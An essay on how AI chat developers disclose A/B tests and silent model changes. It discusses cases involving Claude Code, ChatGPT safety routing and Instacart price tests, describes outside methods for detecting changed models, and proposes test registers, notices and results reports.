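Only advance notice lets people refuse or prepare. Notice during a test helps them make sense of odd answers, and notice afterwards lets them recheck work they did while the test was running. A student who chose Extended thinking for a statistics project in January could, if she happened to read the February entry, have used it to decide which calculations to repeat.

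A developer can announce a change to everyone or tell only the users who get the new version. A public notice also reaches journalists, researchers and people deciding whether to subscribe, but most users never read release notes. A message inside the product reaches the affected users. If only the group with the new version sees it, though, the difference between the groups combines the effect of the change with the effect of the message. The developer can avoid this by showing both groups the same message.

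Some users who know about a test can opt out of it or choose a fixed version, while others can do neither. An opt-out covers one test, whereas a fixed version also protects users from later changes. But users who stay on a fixed version miss repairs, and the developer has to keep old software running. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept the GPT-5 models in a menu for three months so that people could compare the old and new models and switch at their own pace.

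### Whether notice spoils the test

Developers object that people who know about a test behave differently. Koko's messages reportedly stopped working once recipients knew about the AI, which supports this objection. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice changed people's judgments just as much when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

If both test groups see the same notice and react to it in the same way, the reaction cancels out when analysts subtract one group's result from the other's. But the reaction doesn't cancel if the notice makes people especially wary of the new version. The test then measures how wary users respond, and they may respond differently once the notice is gone.

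Opt-outs limit the result to the people who stayed. The developer can keep the arms comparable by letting people opt out before it assigns them, and a short calculation shows how far the result could mislead about everyone. Suppose 5% opt out, and among the rest the milder default raises the share who answer the question about the other side's reasons from 48% to 51%. For the average effect on all users to be zero, the share among those who left would have to fall by

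0.95 × 3 / 0.05 = 57 points

If the people who opted out also started at about 48%, such a fall is impossible. Opt-outs can't erase this benefit, but they could easily hide a rare harm, since people in distress might be more or less likely than others to opt out. The problem shrinks further if the company lets those who opted out keep the old version after launch, because the test will have included the same kind of people who get the new one.

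A developer can meet the first objection by running the test without revealing its details, then telling users what it did and what it found. Knowing the details then can't affect how users behave during the test, but they also can't refuse to take part, and someone who took bad advice learns of it too late. Delayed reporting therefore suits only the low-risk changes that need no more than general notice.

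### Switches and fixed versions that already exist

Some software makers let people refuse all experiments. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a setting that stops it from fetching experiments. Mozilla's Firefox browser has a box that users can untick to refuse "studies", and a page that lists the studies their copy has joined. The list helps a user with a strange fault find out whether an experiment might be responsible.

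A chat company could offer the same switch, since it can already tell which account sends each request. The switch would exempt people from random tests but not from launches, so they would still get whichever version won. It would also gradually change who takes part in the tests. If mostly expert users turned experiments off, the company would tune its assistant to everyone else.

Businesses usually get more control than individuals. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave Enterprise and Edu customers a temporary early-access toggle, while other paying users got the new models as the rollout reached them. Companies whose own programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API can often choose a dated version by name.

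Claude Code's users can pin both the program's version and the model it calls. This reduces their exposure to tests but may not remove it, because the server can still send different instructions to the same version of the program. Users can also reverse some changed defaults individually. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, told users they could opt out of hidden thinking summaries by adding "showThinkingSummaries: true" to a settings file. A button beside the changed feature would also help users who aren't programmers or didn't read that thread.

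### Claude Code's plan mode

In plan mode, Claude Code describes the changes it intends to make and waits for the user's approval before editing anything. In March 2026, a paying user complained in a blog post that Anthropic was testing changes to this mode on subscribers without telling them. The user later withdrew some details in a revised version, but still objected to unannounced experiments on a tool that people pay for and use at work.

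Programmers who discussed the issue also pointed out that a company testing whether Claude Code makes its staff more productive can no longer trust a bad result, because its staff may have been given the worse version in one of Anthropic's tests. Someone replied that the model's answers vary anyway, so a careful researcher already repeats each task many times. But if the software assigns users to versions by hashing their identifiers, every repetition from one account gets the same version. Repeating the task then averages out the random variation between answers, but not the difference between versions.

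The plan is also where users control the agent most, since they reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts. If a test makes plans shorter or vaguer, people may approve work they would otherwise have stopped. A change that affects how well users can supervise the agent should come with at least a notice and an opt-out, as auto mode later did.

### Claude Code and the Pro plan

On the afternoon of April 21, 2026, Anthropic's pricing page began to show the $20-a-month Pro plan without Claude Code. That left the Max plans, at $100 or more, as the cheapest subscriptions with the tool. In *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*, Zitron (2026) reported that a support page titled "Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max plan" now mentioned only the Max plan. Current Pro subscribers still seemed to have access to Claude Code.

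Anthropic had not announced the change. After an uproar online, its head of growth, Amol Avasare, wrote on Twitter that the company was running a small test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers were not affected. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, doubted this because everyone he had talked to saw the new pricing grid. Anthropic restored the public pages within hours. Avasare then said that updating them for the test had been a mistake and had understandably confused the 98% who weren't part of it. He did not say that the test itself had ended, and Willison wondered whether it was still running out of public view.

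The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reports that Avasare also apologised for the confusion. He said that usage had changed a lot and that Anthropic had not built its current plans for it. Computing capacity was scarce across the industry at the time, so Anthropic had reason to ask how many customers would pay more.

The public pages harmed the test as well as the company's reputation. Someone in the other 98% who read the pricing page before signing up would have wrongly believed that she needed the Max plan, and might have gone elsewhere. Because part of the control group also saw the change, comparing the two groups would probably understate how many customers it drove away.

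Willison also listed harms that no A/B test would record. He had spent an hour trying to find out what had happened, he trusted Anthropic's pricing less, and he no longer wanted to teach a tool that his students might not be able to afford. The engineering lead for Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, took the opportunity to promise that his team would consult users well ahead of important changes. A price test on new customers is hard to announce, because people would wait for the cheaper offer. But Anthropic could have told existing subscribers at the start that their plan would not change, and shown the new terms only to the people who would get them.

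### Safety routing in ChatGPT

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models*. The announcement was general, and ChatGPT did not alert people when it switched models. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critical account by one user, lex-au, reports that an investigation published on September 27 traced prompts to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" by reading the technical data that ChatGPT exchanged with the user's browser.

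The Decoder reported that this user's analysis found that even harmless emotional or personal messages went to the stricter model, as did questions about the assistant's persona. Paying customers who had selected GPT-4o were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "UI theater".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, answered in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics", that it switched models temporarily and one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* adds that the company had given itself 120 days to improve the system. In its October 3 release notes, OpenAI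 described the routing again and said that these conversations would now go to an updated GPT-5 Instant, and that this model handled them as well as the reasoning model and answered faster.

OpenAI had given advance notice, but it described a narrower change than the one users experienced. A user who read that the switch applied to "acute distress" would not expect a different model when she mentioned a bad day. A promise to name the model when asked helps only people who already suspect a switch.

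The company had a better case for withholding an opt-out. The people most at risk might be the first to turn the protection off, and GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion. The company could also argue that a pop-up saying the software had detected distress would embarrass people and often be wrong. A small label under every reply naming the model would avoid both problems, because it would not involve guessing at the user's state of mind.

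### Shoppers who compared their prices

In the Pro plan and routing disputes, users found the change from traces on a public page or in their browsers. When no one person can detect a test from what they see, people have to compare what each of them sees. Volunteers did this with grocery prices in September 2025, in a study by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

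In the tests for Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), participants opened Instacart, a grocery delivery service, at the same time, chose the same shop and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They sent in screenshots of the prices and did not buy anything. Four of the five tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room in Washington. Because everyone looked at the same shop at the same moment, neither location nor a price change during the day could explain a difference. The researchers could use data from 193 of the 437 people who submitted prices, since many of the others had missing screenshots or had picked the wrong size or quantity.

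About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. A dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 at one Washington Safeway. For items with more than one price, the highest averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for identical baskets differed by about 7% on average.

The pattern of prices is more informative than the size of the gaps. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all participants fell into one of seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every item. Such matches would almost never occur if the 20 prices fluctuated independently, so to an outsider the groups look like the arms of an experiment.

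The study could not show how Instacart had chosen who paid what. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and earlier use of Instacart where they had the data, and found no statistically meaningful differences. That fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers at random, without using personal or demographic data. But the participants were not a representative sample, and 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out small differences.

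The estimate that these gaps could cost a family $1,200 a year is weaker. It applies the 7% gap to about $17,400 of groceries a year, as if one household always got the most expensive basket and another always got the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices separately by product category and location, as it said, a family's gains and losses would partly cancel out.

Instacart replied that only ten retail partners ran such tests, that the tests were short, and that most customers saw the standard price. It had been more candid in its own marketing, where it wrote that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

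Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes what happened after the researchers published on December 9. At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission within two weeks, and Reuters reported on December 17 that the commission was investigating. Instacart ended the price tests on December 22, as Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) also reported, but it continued to let retailers and brands test discounts and promotions. In January, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

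So a few hundred volunteers with screenshots stopped a programme that no single shopper could have noticed. Their method would work less well on the maker's original 1% test. Instacart's tests put large shares of shoppers in different groups, but only one in 200 of the maker's users would have been in the treatment arm. The chance that 193 volunteers included none of them is

0.995¹⁹³ ≈ 38%

Replies also differ from one another when nothing has changed, so each volunteer would have to ask the same question many times.

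### How repeated questions reveal a changed model

Outsiders can put the same questions to a model at different times and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, the share of numbers it correctly identified as prime or composite fell from 84% to 51%. An earlier draft had tested only prime numbers, so a model that had merely switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" seemed to have lost an ability. Comparing answers can therefore prove that behaviour changed without showing what the change means.

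Running a large set of questions every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper signal. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record these numbers. They repeat the request several times before and after a possible change, and calculate

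*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

*S* is rarely zero even for an unchanged model, because the measurements depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing. To test whether *S* is too large to be chance, the researchers pool all the measurements, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate *S* for each split. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the original, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

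In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Using it to check one endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for checking as often with a short multiple-choice test. The researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. Providers declined to give details, so outsiders could not tell which were deliberate.

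A monitor like this needs a strict threshold. At the usual 5% significance level, 8,760 hourly checks a year would produce about 438 false alarms for each endpoint. The method also depends on providers making log probabilities available, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that limit with a method that needs only the text. It depends on temperature, a setting that determines how much chance affects the choice of the next token. If two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and all others are far behind, the model picks the first with probability

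1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied, so that each token appears half the time, and a tiny update raises the first score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and by the sample-size rule an outsider would need 640,000 answers from each version to detect that. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to more than 99.99%, and a few dozen answers are plenty.

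The researchers call prompts that produce such ties "border inputs". They find them by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints. In laboratory tests, it performed about as well as methods that need log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method.

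Neither method can identify the cause, because new weights, an edited system prompt and a different chip can all shift the scores. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that even a dated model name doesn't rule out such changes. A provider may alter the configuration behind a name and still regard it as the same model.

That paper also cites work by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that tests of outputs alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions. This doesn't contradict the results of the sensitive tests above, because Cai and colleagues considered providers who try to avoid detection. Such a provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that is harder to evade in this way, but tests of this type become weaker when only some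 responses come from the substitute. If the new model answers a share *q* of requests, the difference in the average shrinks to *q* times its size, and an outsider needs 1/*q*² times as many answers to detect it, which is a hundred times as many when *q* is 10%.

### Why personalised chat is harder to check

An API lets the outsider control nearly everything. She can send the same text with no history, set the temperature to its minimum and ask for a dated version of the model. On a chat website, she usually can't set the temperature, the developer adds its own instructions, and a router may choose the model. The assistant may also remember her earlier tests, in which case the model receives different input when she repeats a question.

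Staged rollouts are also hard to check from outside because developers assign chat users to test arms by account. An auditor using an API can learn something from one account, but if her chat account is in the control arm, she will see no change even after ten thousand questions, however sensitive her test is. She needs hundreds of accounts, and new ones opened for the audit may not qualify for a test on established users.

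Outsiders can still study features that don't depend on history. Volunteers could turn off the assistant's memory and each describe the same invented quarrel in 50 new chats. If the assistant endorses the accusation in 2 of 50 replies for most volunteers and in 30 of 50 for a few, those few probably have a different version. The method would detect a change that large. But if the rate rose only from 4% to 7%, one group would get about two such replies in 50 and the other three or four, which is too small a difference to tell with any confidence which version a given volunteer has.

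### What only the developer's records can show

Even if the volunteers do find two groups, they can't tell whether the cause is an experiment, a gradual launch or a fault. Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 would have looked much like an A/B test from outside, because they tended to affect the same users repeatedly.

The developer's records contain the hypothesis behind each test, the limits set beforehand, the number of people given each version, and results that were never published. They show whether a reviewer objected and who overruled her. They also link each version to what happened afterwards, such as whether people came back with the same quarrel. Without these records, an outsider can show that two people were treated differently, but can rarely show that one version was worse for people or that the developer knew it was.

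Some problems surprise the developer too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's maker blamed rogue employees or a bad update. A record of approved changes would not have included an employee's unauthorised edit. Outside monitoring and inspection of records therefore complement each other, because a detected change with no matching entry is itself a warning.

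### Release notes, registers and access for outsiders

**Release notes** are the most common form of disclosure and take little work to produce. OpenAI's describe features in detail, and in August 2026 they also listed changes to its Model Spec, including clearer guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers. Release notes are less useful for judging whether a change helped. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that users should notice "more measured and grounded" replies from GPT-5.2 Instant, but gave no supporting figures. Companies also choose what to include, and usually leave out changes they tried and dropped.

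OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came closer to a results report. OpenAI published it 24 days after its October 2025 update on emotional distress. It compared the new default model with its August predecessor on the same difficult prompts, so readers could see where the new model did better, but not how often either model failed in ordinary use.

**A register of tests** would also cover tests that were dropped. Medical journals already require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, which makes it harder to hide a failure or change the main outcome afterwards. A chat company could likewise register each test's purpose, main metric, guardrails, planned size and stopping rule, in a shorter form of the public record that Polonioli and colleagues propose. At 10,000 tests a year, nobody would read every entry, so a useful register would give full entries only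 for tests that call for an opt-out or an opt-in, and a yearly count of the rest.

Companies will object that a register would reveal their plans to rivals and the hypothesis to users, but they can lodge a sealed entry instead. The company adds a long random string to its plan, runs both through the SHA-256 hash function and publishes the result when the test begins. After the test it publishes the plan and the string, so anyone can repeat the calculation. If the company has changed even one figure in the plan, the results won't match. A dishonest company could still seal five different plans and open only the one that suits it, so the register must number its entries and require the company to open every one by a fixed date.

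**Access for researchers** could let them reach the right arm of a rollout. Feature flags normally let engineers put a chosen account in either arm, so a developer could give approved researchers test accounts that they can switch between the two. They could then put the same questions to both versions without seeing any customer's conversation. To learn what happened to real people, they would need records, which contain family quarrels and medical details. The safest arrangement is for researchers to submit their analysis for the company to run and receive only totals, after its privacy staff have checked that no total describes just a few people. The researchers would still have to trust that the records are complete.

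**An embedded evaluator** works inside the company, with access to its systems, but answers to another organisation. Of the four arrangements, only this one would let someone examine a test while it is running. The evaluator could count the test's arms, recalculate the main result, read the worst replies and compare the decision with the stopping rule. But she depends on the company for her access and perhaps her pay, and working alongside its staff may lead her to see its problems as they do. She needs the right to choose which tests to examine and to publish her conclusions without approval, after at most a short delay to remove personal data and security details. If she lacks those rights, the public learns only what the company decides to release.

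Release notes and honest reports of results may be all that a small company can manage. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford a register and an embedded evaluator, and its mistakes affect far more people.

### A notice and a results report for the family quarrel

Before the first stage, the maker shows this notice to people in both arms when they begin to discuss a personal dispute:

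> **We're testing how the assistant discusses personal disputes.** Software randomly gives some people the current version and others a new one. You can press "Leave the test" to keep the current version for as long as the test runs, and nothing else will change. We count how people respond, and trained reviewers read a sample of conversations after software has removed names and other identifying details. The test will last no more than ten weeks, and we'll publish the results within 30 days of the end, even if the new version does worse. If a reply worries you, you can press "Report", and a person will read it within a day.

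The notice doesn't say that the new version asks for the other person's reasons, since people who expected the question might answer it to be helpful. It also leaves out any reminder that the assistant has heard only one side. Such a reminder is good advice, but it would push users in both arms towards the behaviour the maker wants to measure. The maker can add it for everyone after the test.

The test ended early, when premature endorsements rose at the 5% stage. The maker's report combines the figures from that stage with invented ones for the main metric and the opt-outs.

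| Question | The maker's answer |
|---|---|
| What did we test? | A default that acknowledges that a refusal hurts, then asks what reasons the other person gave. We sealed our plan in the register before the start and have now opened it. |
| Who took part? | 100,000 people had the new version in the first week and 500,000 in the second, with equally large comparison groups. Before we assigned anyone, 4% of those who saw the notice had left. |
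| Did it do what we hoped? | Partly. The share who answered the question rose from 48% to 50%. |
| Did anything get worse? | Yes. The assistant took the user's side too early in 4.3% of disputes, compared with 4.0% under the current version. In the second week the likely range for the increase was 0.05 to 0.55 percentage points. |
| What did we do? | We returned everyone to the current version, as our plan required. |
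| How many people did this affect? | We estimate about 180 more premature endorsements than the current version would have given. |
| What don't we know? | Whether relationships suffered, how the people discussed were affected, and whether the new version changed the number of users in a mental health crisis. The test was too short and too small to tell. |
| Who checked this? | An outside evaluator recalculated the results from our records and has published her own comments. |

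The 180 are 0.3% of the 60,000 disputes that people brought to the new version over the two weeks. The maker can't say which 180, because the old default would have given some of the same replies. But it knows which conversations used the new version, and it can add a line linking to the report at the top of each. The man can then see that a test version gave him its opinion of his sister, and read the advice again before he acts on it.
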